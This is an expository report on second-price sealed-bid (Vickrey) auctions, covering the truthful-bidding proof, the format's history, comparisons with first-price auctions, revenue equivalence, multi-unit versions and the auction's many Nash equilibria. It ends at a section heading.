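# Second-price sealed-bid auctions: truthful bidding, equilibrium, welfare and limited information

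## What is a second-price sealed-bid auction?

In a second-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid for an item, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Economists also call it the Vickrey auction, after William Vickrey, who analysed it in 1961. It is best known for the property that a bidder who knows what the item is worth to them can do no better than bid that amount, whatever the other bidders do.

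Suppose that three bidders, A, B and C, want the same item. It is worth 10 to A, 7 to B and 4 to C, and each bids that amount. A wins and pays 7, which was B's bid, while B and C pay nothing. A's bid made A the winner but did not affect the price, since A would also have won and paid 7 with a bid of 8 or 50. *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025), a set of Brown University lecture notes, states the convention that a random draw picks the winner if two bidders tie for the highest bid.

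### Values, strategies and welfare

The numbers 10, 7 and 4 are private values, meaning that each is what the item is worth to one bidder, regardless of what anyone else knows or thinks of it. A collector who wants a stamp only to complete an album has a private value for it. An oil company bidding for drilling rights does not, because the worth of the rights depends on how much oil is in the ground, and a rival's geological survey would change the company's own estimate. In the extreme case, which Klemperer (1999) calls the pure common-value model in *Auction Theory*, the item is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much. This report starts with private values, for which the theory is simplest.

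A bidder's utility is its value minus the price if it wins, and zero if it loses. If v is the bidder's value and m is the highest rival bid, a bidder that bids more than m wins and earns v − m, while one that bids less than m loses and earns zero. In the example, A faces m = 7 and earns 3, while B and C both face m = 10 and earn zero. So m is both the amount a bidder must beat to win and the price it pays if it does.

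Truthful bidding means bidding exactly one's value, overbidding means bidding more, and underbidding means bidding less. A strategy is dominant if it never does worse than any other strategy, whatever the other bidders do, and sometimes does better. Game theorists call this weak dominance because another strategy may do equally well on a given occasion, as A's bid of 8 would have done. A short proof shows that truthful bidding is dominant in a second-price sealed-bid auction when values are private.

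A Nash equilibrium, a weaker idea than a dominant strategy, is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by departing alone. The truthful bids of 10, 7 and 4 form one. A cannot win at a lower price by changing its bid. B could win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to it. C would lose even more by outbidding A. If every player has a dominant strategy, those strategies together form a Nash equilibrium, but a game may have other equilibria too, and this auction has many.

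Welfare is the total value of the allocation to all parties, with payments counted as transfers between them. If the seller has no use for the item, selling it to A at a price of 7 produces a welfare of 10, of which A keeps 3 and the seller receives 7. At a price of 9, welfare would still be 10, but A would keep 1 and the seller would receive 9. Selling to B would produce a welfare of only 7 at any price. Whether an auction maximises welfare therefore depends on who gets the item, and the price matters only through its effect on how people bid.

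### First-price and ascending auctions

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the bids are also secret and the highest bidder also wins, but the winner pays its own bid. Bidding truthfully is now pointless, because if A bids its value of 10 and wins, it pays 10 and gains nothing. A has to bid less than its value, and how much less depends on the other bidders. If A knew that B would bid 7, it would bid slightly more than 7. Since it doesn't know, it has to weigh a better price against a greater risk of losing. Firms buying goods and governments awarding contracts or mining leases commonly use this format, according to *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics.

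The Dutch auction, named after the flower markets of the Netherlands, is an open auction in which the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. Bidders learn nothing before that moment, so choosing when to accept is the same as choosing a bid in a first-price sealed-bid auction.

In an ascending clock auction, the price rises continuously, and bidders drop out for good when they no longer want to pay it. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the last rival left. With the same three bidders, C leaves at 4, B leaves at 7, and A gets the item for 7. The clock auction is a simplified version of the English auction, in which people call out bids, and it prevents large jumps in the bidding.

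An ascending auction has the same outcome as a second-price sealed-bid auction, and the reasoning is the same, since a bidder with a private value should stay in until the price reaches that value. Klemperer notes that the two formats are equivalent only if values are private or there are just two bidders. Otherwise, the remaining bidders in an ascending auction learn something about the item's worth from when others quit, and they cannot use this information in a sealed-bid auction. Even with private values, people behave differently in the two formats, which one would not expect from theory alone.

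### The problem Vickrey set out to solve

Vickrey came to auctions by way of a different question. *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, the 1961 paper, opens with a suggestion by the economist Abba Lerner. In markets with too few traders for proper competition, Lerner thought, a state agency might restore an efficient outcome through "counterspeculation". Lerner did not make clear how. (Later writers on auctions use the word for a bidder's guesses about its rivals, but in Vickrey's paper it means the agency's intervention.)

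Vickrey saw that the agency would need honest reports of how much each trader would buy or sell at every price to find the right one, but that traders would have a reason to understate these amounts in the hope of moving the price in their favor. He worked out payments that removed this reason. The agency would pay each seller an amount computed from the buyers' demand and the other sellers' supply, so that a seller's own report would determine how much it sold but a false report could not raise its profit. However, the agency would pay sellers more than it collected from buyers, and Vickrey doubted that anyone could justify the expense of carrying out the scheme in full.

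Vickrey observed that when a single indivisible item is sold in an ordinary ascending auction, bidding stops at about the second-highest value, because only one interested bidder is left at that point. The item goes to the person who values it most, without anyone having to predict how the others will bid. A Dutch auction does not guarantee this result, because each bidder must consider what the others will probably do, while the others are doing the same.

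Vickrey analysed this as a game in which each player draws a card showing what the prize is worth to that player, from a deck whose composition everyone knows, and then bids without seeing the other cards. He solved the game using Nash equilibrium. In the simplest case there are N players, and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a common maximum. In equilibrium, each player bids (N − 1)/N of its value. With three players that is two thirds, so A, B and C would bid about 6.67, 4.67 and 2.67. A still wins, but pays 6.67 instead of 7. Over many draws the average price is the same under both rules, but it varies more from sale to sale under the second-price rule.

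In this case the guesswork does no damage to the allocation. Everyone shades by the same proportion, so the bids stand in the same order as the values. The order can break down as soon as the bidders differ in what others know about them, and Vickrey solved one such case completely. Bidder 2's value is 0.8, and both bidders know it. Bidder 1's value, v, may be anything from 0 to 1, and only bidder 1 knows it. Bidder 2 cannot settle on a fixed bid, because bidder 1 would just top it whenever that was worthwhile. In equilibrium bidder 2 therefore bids at random between 0.4 and 0.64. Bidder 1, if its value is above 0.4, bids

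0.8 × (1 − 0.8/(4v)).

With a value of 0.7, bidder 1 bids about 0.57. Under Vickrey's formula for bidder 2's random bids, that bid wins about 72 percent of the time, even though bidder 2 values the item at 0.8. This happens without either bidder making an error, because the pricing rule gives both of them reason to bid below their values, and they do so by different amounts. Real bidders may also misjudge their rivals or never work out the equilibrium, which creates further ways for the item to go to a bidder who values it less.

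This mattered beyond flower markets because the usual sealed-tender procedure, in which the best bid wins at the price it names, is logically the same game as the Dutch auction. Construction contracts, property sales and security issues all used this procedure. Vickrey therefore asked whether some sealed-bid procedure would correspond to the ascending auction in the same way. His answer was to let the highest bidder win but charge the second-highest bid.

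Besides improving allocation, the second-price rule saves bidders effort. Under first-price rules, a bidder needs to appraise the whole market, including what the item is worth to others and how they are likely to bid. Vickrey called this appraisal "entirely superfluous" under the second-price rule, because each bidder can concentrate on what the item is worth to them. Vickrey also considered charging the third-highest bid, but this would be no improvement, because bidders would then have reason to bid somewhat above their values. How far above would depend on what others did, so bidders would again have to guess how others would bid.

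Vickrey concluded that when bidders are alike, the seller can expect the same average price as before. When bidders differ, the seller may gain or lose from the change, and bidders who know more about their rivals tend to lose that advantage. Vickrey admitted that he reached his conclusions about differing bidders by extrapolating "rather rashly from a single example".

### Sales under the rule before 1961

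Stamp dealers had been using the procedure for decades when Vickrey proposed it, though economists long credited his paper with inventing it. The earliest case that Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, could find was a postal sale held in 1893 by Wainwright & Lewis of Northampton, Massachusetts, who promised to sell each lot at a small advance on the second-highest bid. In 1897 the New York dealer William P. Brown explained the same rule with an example in which bidders offer $1.60, $2 and $10, and the $10 bidder gets the lot for $2.10, one bidding increment above the second-highest bid. He justified this price as the lowest at which the bidder could have had the lot if all the competitors had been present. Vickrey later made this correspondence with the ascending auction exact. A collector of old stamp catalogues estimated for Lucking-Reiley that at least several hundred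 firms had run such sales before 1961.

*Goethe's Second-Price Auction* (Moldovanu and Tietzel, 1998) describes an older instance. In 1797 Goethe offered a poem to a publisher and left a sealed note stating his price with an intermediary. If the publisher offered less than this price, there would be no sale. If the publisher offered more, he would pay only the price in the note. There was only one buyer, so Goethe's hidden price set the payment as a second bid would. Moldovanu and Tietzel think Goethe wanted to learn what the publisher truly believed the poem was worth. The intermediary spoiled the plan by hinting at the price, and the publisher offered exactly that amount.

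The dealers had no theory of why the rule worked or how it affected the allocation. Vickrey provided one, as part of the work for which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1996) awarded him a share of the Nobel prize in economics, days before his death. Vickrey thought less highly of it, and the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *William S. Vickrey* (1998) quotes him calling it "one of my digressions into abstract economics".

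### What bidders do not know

One sense of "limited information" in writing on this auction concerns what the bidders and seller know before the bidding. Bidder A knows that the item is worth 10 to A, but not that it is worth 7 to B and 4 to C, and the seller knows none of these values. If the seller knew them, it would hardly need an auction, since it could offer A the item at just under 10. Under first-price rules, this lack of information also makes bidding harder, because a good bid depends on what rivals are likely to offer. Under the second-price rule with private values, A can bid well without knowing anything about B and C, or even how many rivals there are.

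The other sense concerns what bidders learn afterwards, which matters when the same parties meet repeatedly. Tan, Khalili and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Making Decentralized Offloading Decisions*, use the auction to let vehicles compete for computing capacity on nearby servers. In the typical arrangement they describe, a bidder never sees the other bids and learns only whether it has won and, if so, the price. In the example, A would learn that it had won at a price of 7, while C would learn only that it had lost, and so that someone had bid at least 4. Tan and colleagues consider this an advantage because the owners of autonomous vehicles are reluctant to share private information and the network has less to transmit.

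The auctioneer decides how much bidders see. Vickrey wanted the winner to see the second-highest bid, as evidence that it was genuine. For sales by public bodies, he suggested publishing the price and perhaps keeping the top bid secret. In Tan and colleagues' model, every bidder, including those who lost, observes the price after each round. *The Role of Transparency in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Unknown Valuations* (2023) defines levels of feedback for first-price auctions where a bidder may not know its own value for an item until it has won and tried it. With "full" feedback, the bidder always sees both its value and the highest rival bid, m. With "bandit" feedback, it sees its value only when it wins and never sees m. In a second-price auction, the winner always learns m because that is the price it pays, but the losers may not learn the price.

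## Why is it best to bid one's true value?

Truthful bidding is dominant in a second-price sealed-bid auction because a bidder's bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not the price paid for winning. One can prove this by comparing a truthful bid with every other possible bid, for each possible value of the highest rival bid, m.

### The proof

Once the highest competing bid, m, is fixed, a bidder with value v earns zero by bidding below m and v − m by bidding above it. The Brown University lecture notes plot these earnings as a step at m. The bidder therefore only needs to bid on the side of m where earnings are higher.

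If m is below v, a truthful bid wins and A gains v − m. Any other bid above m yields the same gain, but a bid below m loses and A gains nothing. For example, if A's value is 10 and m is 7, A forgoes a gain of 3 by bidding 6.

Now suppose m is above v, so that winning costs more than the item is worth. A truthful bid loses and earns zero, as does any other bid below m. A bid above m wins at a loss. If A bids 13 when m is 12, it pays 12 for something worth 10 and loses 2.

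If m equals v, winning and losing both earn zero, so the bid makes no difference. A bid that ties with m leads to a random draw between earning v − m and earning zero, so its expected payoff is no higher than the larger of the two. The table shows what A, whose value is 10, earns from three bids.

| Highest rival bid m | A bids 6 | A bids 10 | A bids 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
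| 12 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The truthful bid is at least as good as the others in every row. It does strictly better than any other bid when m lies between that bid and v, which completes the proof. For all other values of m, a wrong bid does no harm.

### Why the price has to be the second-highest bid

Ausubel and Milgrom explain in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that truthful bidding is best because only a truthful bid ensures that a bidder wins exactly when it is willing to pay the price. Like Goethe's publisher, A faces a price that it can neither see nor influence. A does best to accept that price if it is below A's value and refuse it otherwise, and a truthful bid does this automatically.

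Under the second-price rule, the winner pays the highest rival bid, which is also the amount it had to beat. Truthful bidding would not be dominant if the winner paid the third-highest bid instead, even though the winner's own bid would still have no effect on the price. Suppose that A's value is 10 and its rivals bid 12 and 5. Under the third-price rule, a truthful bid loses, while a bid of 13 wins the item for 5, because A has to beat 12 but pays only 5. Vickrey rejected a third-price rule because it gives bidders this reason to overbid.

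The highest rival bid, m, is the only price that works. Suppose that a rule makes truthful bidding dominant, always gives the item to whoever values it most, and charges losers nothing. With the rivals' bids fixed, the winner's price, p, cannot depend on its own bid, because the winner would then choose whichever winning bid gave the lowest price. If p were below m, a bidder with a value between p and m would overbid to win. If p were above m, a bidder with a value between m and p would win by bidding truthfully but pay more than its value, so it would do better to bid less and lose. So p must equal m. Ausubel and Milgrom prove a more general version, due to Holmström, for sales of many different items. Under mild conditions, the only rule with these three properties is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the others.

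### What a bidder can ignore

The proof never mentions how likely any value of m is. This is why a bidder can ignore the number of its rivals and their values. Nor does it matter whether those values tend to rise and fall together with its own, or whether the rivals are bidding sensibly. As Georganas, Levin and McGee (2017), in *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions*, put it, the strategy requires only that the bidder itself be rational. (An equilibrium argument, by contrast, usually requires a bidder to predict correctly what the others will do.)

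If a bidder knows its value, its attitude to risk is also irrelevant. For a given m, it chooses between two certain amounts, such as 3 and 0, and any bidder prefers the larger, however cautious it is. Attitude to risk does matter when the item's worth is uncertain. If the item is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20, a bidder who is indifferent to risk should bid 10, while a cautious one should bid the most it would pay for the gamble, which is less than 10.

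Mistaken beliefs about rivals do no harm either. People often assume that others share their tastes, so a collector who loves an item may overestimate what other collectors would pay for it. In *Payment Design under Belief Disagreement*, Lu and Zhang (2026) cite research by Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, who found that this habit can raise bids in first-price auctions but leaves truthful bidding unchanged in second-price auctions with private values. Lu and Zhang calculate what sellers might earn from such mistakes, using records of 1,000 eBay auctions of collectors' proof sets to put the results in dollars. With four buyers, the second-price auction earns $16.84 on average, while the first-price auction earns around $21 if buyers hold distorted beliefs. The records do not include what real buyers believed, so the difference of about $4 shows only how much beliefs could matter.

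Ausubel and Milgrom conclude that under this rule one can more reliably predict that the item will go to whoever values it most, because the prediction doesn't depend on assumptions about what the bidders know about each other. But it does depend on the bidders choosing the dominant strategy, and the auction has other equilibria in which they don't.

### How much a wrong bid costs

Dominance says which bid is best but not by how much, and near the true value the answer is very little. Suppose that m is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a bidder with value v bids b instead. The mistake matters only if m falls between v and b, which happens with probability |b − v|. When it does, the loss ranges from zero to |b − v| and averages half of that. The expected cost is therefore

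(b − v)²/2.

Bidding 0.1 above or below one's true value lowers expected earnings by 0.005, and an error of 0.01 lowers them by a hundredth of that. A truthful bidder with value v expects to earn v²/2, which is 0.245 if v is 0.7, so bidding 0.6 or 0.8 instead would reduce its expected earnings by about 2 percent.

The cost also depends on how often the highest rival bid is close to the bidder's value. Suppose there are six bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other five bid truthfully. Overbidding by 0.1 then costs a bidder with a value of 0.5 about 0.003 on average, and a bidder with a value of 0.9 about 0.022. The bidder with the lower value is rarely close to winning, so overbidding seldom changes its result.

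Weed, Perchet and Rigollet (2015) generalize this argument in *Online learning in repeated auctions*. They assume that the chance of m falling within u above the bidder's value is at most proportional to u^α. The expected loss from overbidding by u is then at most proportional to u^(1+α). When rival bids are spread smoothly around the value, α is 1 and the loss is of the order of the squared error, as above. When they bunch just above the value, α is smaller and overbidding costs more. In the extreme case where m is always 0.05 above v, a bidder who overbids by 0.1 loses 0.05 every time.

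Georganas and colleagues tested whether the size of this penalty affects how people bid. In their experiment, students bid in groups of three or six with values drawn evenly between 0 and 100, and the experimenters multiplied any losses by 0.1, 1 or 20. Truthful bidding is dominant in all three cases, because a truthful bidder never makes a loss. In sessions with groups of three, the average overbid was about 2.8 when the multiplier was 1. It rose to 7.5 when the multiplier fell to 0.1, then dropped to 1.1 when the multiplier increased to 20.

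With ordinary or reduced losses, bidders lost money in only 5.8 percent of auctions, and the median loss was $0.10. For a student with a value of 50 and two truthful rivals, an overbid of 2.8 costs only about 0.04 experimental units on average, or a fifth of a cent at the exchange rate in those sessions. This weak incentive can explain why students failed to notice their errors and kept making them, but not why most of the errors were overbids, since an underbid of the same size costs about as little.

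### Why the first-price auction is harder

In a first-price auction, by contrast, the best bid depends on what the rivals are likely to do. Brown University's *Bayes-Nash Equilibrium in the First-Price Auction* (2025) derives the equilibrium that Vickrey found for n bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose that every rival bids (n − 1)/n of its value. A bid of z then beats a given rival if that rival's value is below nz/(n − 1), and beats all n − 1 of them with probability (nz/(n − 1))^(n−1). The bidder's expected gain is this probability times v − z. Leaving out the constant factor, it has to choose z to maximise

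z^(n−1) × (v − z).

Setting the derivative to zero gives (n − 1)(v − z) = z, so the best bid is z = (n − 1)v/n. The rivals follow the same rule, so no bidder gains by departing from it.

In a first-price auction, a bidder's best bid depends on what it assumes about the others. A bidder with a value of 0.8 should bid 0.4 against one rival and 0.72 against nine. If it is sure that its only rival never bids more than 0.3, it should not bid more than about 0.3. In a second-price auction, it should bid 0.8 in all three cases.

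Small mistakes also do little harm in the first-price auction. With two bidders in equilibrium, a bid that is 0.1 away from the best one lowers the bidder's expected payoff by 0.02, provided that it stays below the highest bid a rival might make. This is four times the loss in the second-price auction. But the best bid changes whenever the rivals' behavior changes, so a bidder has to find out what it is.

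Potfer and Perchet (2025), in *Comparing Uniform Price and Discriminatory Multi-Unit Auctions through Regret Minimization*, study how much a bidder loses while learning what to bid. The bidder knows its value and faces rival bids from a fixed but unknown distribution over T rounds. Its regret is how much less it earns in total than the best fixed bid would have earned. They prove that in a first-price auction where the bidder learns only whether it won and what it paid, regret must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3) in the worst case, whatever method the bidder uses. At that rate, a thousand times as many rounds brings a hundred times as much regret. If the bidder sees the rival bids after every round, regret can grow as slowly as the square root of T, up to logarithmic factors. In a second-price auction, the bidder has no regret if it bids its value from the first round.

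### What the seller earns

Charging the second-highest bid need not reduce the seller's revenue, because bidders bid more than they would under the first-price rule. For example, consider two bidders with independent values, uniform between 0 and 1. Under the second-price rule, both bid truthfully and the price is the lower value, which averages 1/3. Under the first-price rule, both bid half their value, so the price is half the higher value. The higher value averages 2/3, so the price again averages 1/3. For n bidders, the average price is (n − 1)/(n + 1) under both rules.

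The two prices differ in any particular sale. If the values are 0.9 and 0.3, the first-price auction raises 0.45 and the second-price auction raises 0.3. If the values are 0.9 and 0.8, they raise 0.45 and 0.8 respectively. Vickrey's formulas imply that with two bidders the standard deviation of the price is twice as large under the second-price rule.

This is a case of the revenue equivalence theorem. If a bidder's value rises by a small amount, its expected gain rises by that amount times its probability of winning, because an item it would have won anyway is now worth more to it. So if two auctions always give the item to the same bidder, and a bidder with a value of zero gains nothing in either, each bidder must have the same expected gain in both. The total value is also the same, so the expected revenue left for the seller must be the same too.

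The theorem needs more assumptions than the dominance proof does. Its usual form, set out in *Open vs. Sealed* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026), requires that bidders have independent private values drawn from the same distribution, that they be indifferent to risk, and that the item go to the bidder who values it most. If bidders' values come from different distributions, a first-price auction may give the item to someone who doesn't value it most, as in Vickrey's example of a bidder whose value everyone knows. Bidders who dislike risk bid higher in a first-price auction to make winning more likely. This can raise the seller's revenue above that of a second-price auction, where risk aversion does not change their bids.

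Adadurov and colleagues study a market in which bidders' values are probably not independent. On the Ethereum blockchain, trading programs called searchers compete for profits from the order in which transactions are processed. They all watch the same market prices, so an opportunity valuable to one is usually valuable to the rest. In simulations with five bidders and moderately correlated values, second-price and English auctions raised 17 percent more revenue than first-price auctions. When values were independent, all three formats raised the same revenue.

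### Several identical slots

The argument extends to k identical items, such as slots on a server, if each bidder wants only one. The k highest bidders each get one and pay the highest losing bid, the (k+1)th highest overall. To win, a bidder has to beat the kth-highest of its rivals' bids, which then becomes the highest losing bid and sets the price. The bidder can't influence this rival bid, so the earlier proof applies with that bid in place of m.

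Suppose A, B and C, with values of 10, 7 and 4, compete for two slots. If they bid truthfully, A and B win and pay 4 each. A earns 6 and B earns 3.

A seller might prefer to charge the lowest winning bid, which is 7 in this example. B would then pay its full value and earn nothing. If B bid 5 instead, it would still win a slot but pay only 5, earning 2. B's bid sets the price, so B has a reason to bid below its value. A bidder usually cannot tell in advance whether its bid will be the lowest winning one, so every bidder has some reason to do the same. With a single slot, the lowest winning bid is the only winning bid, and the auction is a first-price auction.

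The distinction matters because the two rules look so alike. Mezzetti and Tsetlin (2007), in *On the Lowest-Winning-Bid and the Highest-Losing-Bid Auctions*, point out that theorists usually assume the highest losing bid sets the price, while actual sales of treasury bills and electricity usually charge the lowest winning bid. They show that bidders shade under the latter rule much as they do in a first-price auction, and that the shading disappears only as the number of losing bidders grows. For independent uniform values, their formula reduces to a bid of

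(n − k)v/(n − k + 1),

where n − k is the number of losers. With 100 bidders and 90 slots, each bids about 91 percent of its value. With 100 bidders and 99 slots, each bids only half, despite the large number of participants.

Burkett and Woodward (2020), in *Uniform-Price Auctions with a Last Accepted Bid Pricing Rule*, find a similar link to first-price bidding in a model where bidders may want several units. Under a restriction on total demand, equilibrium bids are the same as in a first-price auction for a single item.

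As with a single item, the seller need not lose revenue by charging the highest losing bid instead of the lowest winning bid. Suppose three bidders compete for two slots, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Under the first rule, bidders bid truthfully and the winners pay the lowest of the three values, which averages 1/4. Under the second, everyone bids half their value, so the price is half the middle value, which also averages 1/4.

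Truthful bidding is no longer best when the slots are sold one at a time under the second-price rule, because a bidder who loses the first slot can still try for the next one. Vickrey calculated that when N similar bidders with uniformly distributed values compete for two items sold in succession, each should bid (N − 2)/(N − 1) of its value for the first. With three bidders, each bids half its value for the first item, and the average price is again 1/4 for each item.

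The (k+1)th-price rule also stops being truthful once a bidder wants more than one slot, because its bid for a second slot may set the price it pays for the first. In Potfer and Perchet's model, a bidder that learns only its own results over T rounds has zero worst-case regret if it wants one slot, but its worst-case regret grows roughly with the square root of T if it wants two and with T^(2/3) if it wants three or more.

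## Which Nash equilibria does the auction have?

The second-price sealed-bid auction has many Nash equilibria, including truthful bidding. In some of the others, a bidder who barely values the item wins it and pays nothing.

If bidders know each other's values, a strategy is a single bid, and the truthful bids of 10, 7 and 4 in the first example form an equilibrium. If values are private, a strategy is a rule that assigns a bid to every value the bidder might have. A set of such rules is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium if no bidder can raise its expected earnings by changing its own rule. Truthful bidding meets this condition too, because a bid that is best for every m is also best on average.

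### Equilibria when everyone knows the values

Suppose everyone knows all the values and nobody bids at random. Leaving ties aside, a set of bids is an equilibrium if it meets two conditions. The highest losing bid must not exceed the winner's value, or the winner would rather lose. The winning bid must be at least as high as every loser's value, or a loser could gain by outbidding the winner and paying the winning bid. The table applies these conditions to A, B and C, whose values are 10, 7 and 4.

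| Winner | Winning bid | Possible prices | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 or more | 0 to 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 or more | 0 to 7 | 7 |
| C | 10 or more | 0 to 4 | 4 |

Any of the three bidders can win in equilibrium, even C. The price can also be higher than the 7 that A pays under truthful bidding. If A bids 10 and B bids 9, neither gains by changing its bid alone, and the seller receives 9. B bids above its value but pays nothing because it loses.

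### The wrong bidder can win for nothing

*Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026) gives the standard example of a bad equilibrium. Two bidders have values of 1 and B, where B > 1. The first bids B + 1 and the second bids 0, so the first wins and pays nothing.

The first bidder earns 1, and it could not earn more with any other bid because the price is already zero. The second bidder earns nothing, but it could win only by bidding more than B + 1, and it would then pay B + 1 for something worth B. Neither bidder gains by changing only its own bid, so the bids form an equilibrium.

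Welfare is 1 in this equilibrium and would be B if the second bidder had won. The price of anarchy, which is the optimal welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, is therefore B. If B is 1,000, the auction achieves a thousandth of the possible welfare. Since B can be any number, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. *Corruption in Auctions* (2021) describes this result as folklore.

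*Price of Anarchy for Greedy Auctions* (Lucier and Borodin, 2018) gives the Vickrey auction as an example of a truthful mechanism whose welfare guarantee does not carry over to all its Nash equilibria. The guarantee holds if everyone plays the dominant strategy of bidding truthfully, but a Nash equilibrium only requires each bid to be a best response to the others' actual bids.

The first bidder's plan would be much less convincing in an ascending clock auction because, unlike with a sealed bid, the bidder could reconsider as the price rose. Once the price passed 1, the first bidder would want to leave, so the second would have little reason to fear that the first would stay until B + 1.

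Similar equilibria exist when values are private. In an example from *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020), all values lie between 0 and 1, one bidder always bids 1, and the rest always bid 0. The others could win only by paying 1, which is at least as much as the item is worth to them. The first bidder therefore always gets the item, however little they value it.

The welfare lost in this kind of equilibrium depends on how the values are distributed. If n bidders have independent values uniform on [0, 1], the fixed winner's value averages 1/2 and the highest value averages n/(n + 1), so truthful bidding produces less than twice as much welfare. The ratio is larger when high values are rare. Suppose each of ten bidders independently has a value of 1 with probability 1 percent and a value of 0 otherwise. Average welfare is then 0.01 with a fixed winner and about 0.096 with truthful bidding.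 When all n values come from the same distribution, the ratio for this kind of equilibrium cannot exceed n, because the highest value is never more than the sum of all the values.

### The right bidder can also win for nothing

If A bids 10 while B and C bid 0, A wins and pays nothing. This is an equilibrium because B and C could win only by paying 10. The item goes to the bidder who values it most, so welfare is at its maximum, but the seller receives 0 instead of 7.

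Low-revenue equilibria of this kind do not affect the price of anarchy, which counts payments as transfers, but they matter to a seller that needs the money, such as a government selling licences. Nobody overbids in them, whereas in the bad case above the winner overbids and the loser underbids. Bidders who agreed beforehand to bid this way would be a bidding ring, but the equilibrium requires no agreement.

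### Three or more bidders with private values

With three or more bidders and independent private values, all the equilibria follow one pattern, even though each bidder can choose any rule for turning values into bids. Blume and Heidhues showed this for a single item in *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction* (2004). Blume, Heidhues and colleagues extended the result to several identical items and explained the reasoning behind it in *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction* (2006).

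Each bidder's value may fall anywhere between zero and a common maximum. An equilibrium has a critical value, b\*, and one bidder with a special role, whom Blume and colleagues call the high bidder. Every bidder whose value is above b\* bids truthfully. A bidder whose value is below b\* bids b\* if it is the high bidder and zero otherwise.

If b\* is zero, everyone always bids truthfully. At the other extreme, one bidder always bids at least the maximum possible value and the rest always bid zero, as in the example from *Learning in repeated auctions*. There are no other equilibria, apart from differences in bidding at values that occur with probability zero.

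Suppose that values are uniform between 0 and 1, b\* is 0.6, and A is the high bidder. If the values of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the bids are 0.6, 0 and 0, and A gets the item for nothing although both rivals value it more. If B's value is 0.8 instead, B wins and pays 0.6. B would have paid only 0.4 under truthful bidding, so the seller sometimes earns more in this equilibrium.

This is an equilibrium because no bidder can gain by changing its bid. If B's value is 0.5, it could win only at a loss, because A never bids less than 0.6. If A's value is 0.2, its bid of 0.6 wins only when B and C both have values below 0.6. They then bid zero, so A pays nothing, and bidding 0.2 would give it the same result. A bidder with a value above 0.6 can do no better than bid that value, because truthful bidding is weakly dominant.

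The effect on welfare and revenue is fairly small unless b\* is high. With three bidders and uniform values, average welfare is (3 − b\*⁴)/4 and average revenue is (1 − b\*⁴)/2. When b\* is 0.6, welfare is about 4 percent below its truthful level of 0.75, and revenue is 13 percent below its truthful level of 0.5. A's expected earnings rise from 0.083 to 0.195, while B's and C's each fall from 0.083 to 0.044. Blume and colleagues describe all the non-truthful equilibria as collusive in the sense that somebody sometimes wins at a price of zero, but in this example B and C would prefer truthful bidding.

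With only two bidders, the auction has more equilibria. For example, each bidder can bid truthfully unless its value lies between 0.2 and 0.5, in which case A bids 0.5 and B bids 0.2. Neither ever faces a rival bid between 0.2 and 0.5, so neither would gain by bidding truthfully in that range.

A third bidder, C, upsets this arrangement whatever it bids in the gap. If C bids 0.2 like B, the two sometimes tie while A's value is below 0.2, and either could gain by bidding slightly more. If C bids 0.5 like A, those two sometimes tie, and the winner pays more than its value. If C bids in between, A or B might have to pay C's bid, which gives them reason to bid truthfully in the gap. Blume and colleagues call this a contagion effect. A gap that starts at zero is still possible because the high bidder always bids at least b\*, so B and C can never win cheaply by outbidding each other.

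Blume and colleagues point out that no bidder in these equilibria would want to change its bid even after learning everyone's values. The equilibria with a critical value below the maximum also don't depend on how likely the various values are, or on whether newcomers might have higher values than anyone before. They do depend on the high bidder taking part. If A were absent, B and C would compete only with each other, and bidding zero would no longer be best for them.

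### Why a reserve price removes the other equilibria

In both versions of the theorem, the seller can eliminate all but one equilibrium by setting any reserve price above zero and below the highest possible value. In the remaining equilibrium, bidders bid truthfully when their values are above the reserve price and otherwise stay out.

If the same example has b\* at 0.6 and a reserve price of 0.1, A can no longer safely bid 0.6 when its value is 0.05, because it may win and have to pay 0.1. A therefore stays out whenever its value is below 0.1.

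B can now gain by bidding truthfully. If its value is 0.3, A stays out and C's value is below 0.6, so that C bids zero, B can win the item for 0.1 and earn 0.2. A stays out and C bids zero with probability 0.06, so bidding 0.3 instead of zero raises B's expected earnings by 0.012. The same reasoning applies to C. But once B and C are bidding in this range, A can no longer safely bid 0.6 when its value is 0.2, because it might have to pay 0.3. The same reasoning extends to all values above the reserve price, until everyone bids truthfully.

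This reduces welfare very little. In the example, all three values are below 0.1, leaving the item unsold, in only one in a thousand auctions on average. In theory, an even smaller reserve price would work, but the incentive would shrink too. At a reserve price of 0.01, B gains less than 0.002 from the first step in the argument. The students in the experiment by Georganas and colleagues responded to the size of the penalty for a wrong bid, so a very small reserve price might not change much in practice.

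The remedy also relies on uncertainty about the bidders' values. If the values are known to be 1 and B, a reserve price of 0.5 does not eliminate the bad equilibrium, since the first bidder still gains 0.5 by winning. The seller would need a reserve price between 1 and B. When values are private information, any effective reserve price works because the high bidder's value might be below the reserve price. The theorem also requires at least three bidders. With two, the equilibrium with a gap between 0.2 and 0.5 remains an equilibrium under a reserve price of 0.1.

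### Can one dismiss equilibria that use dominated bids?

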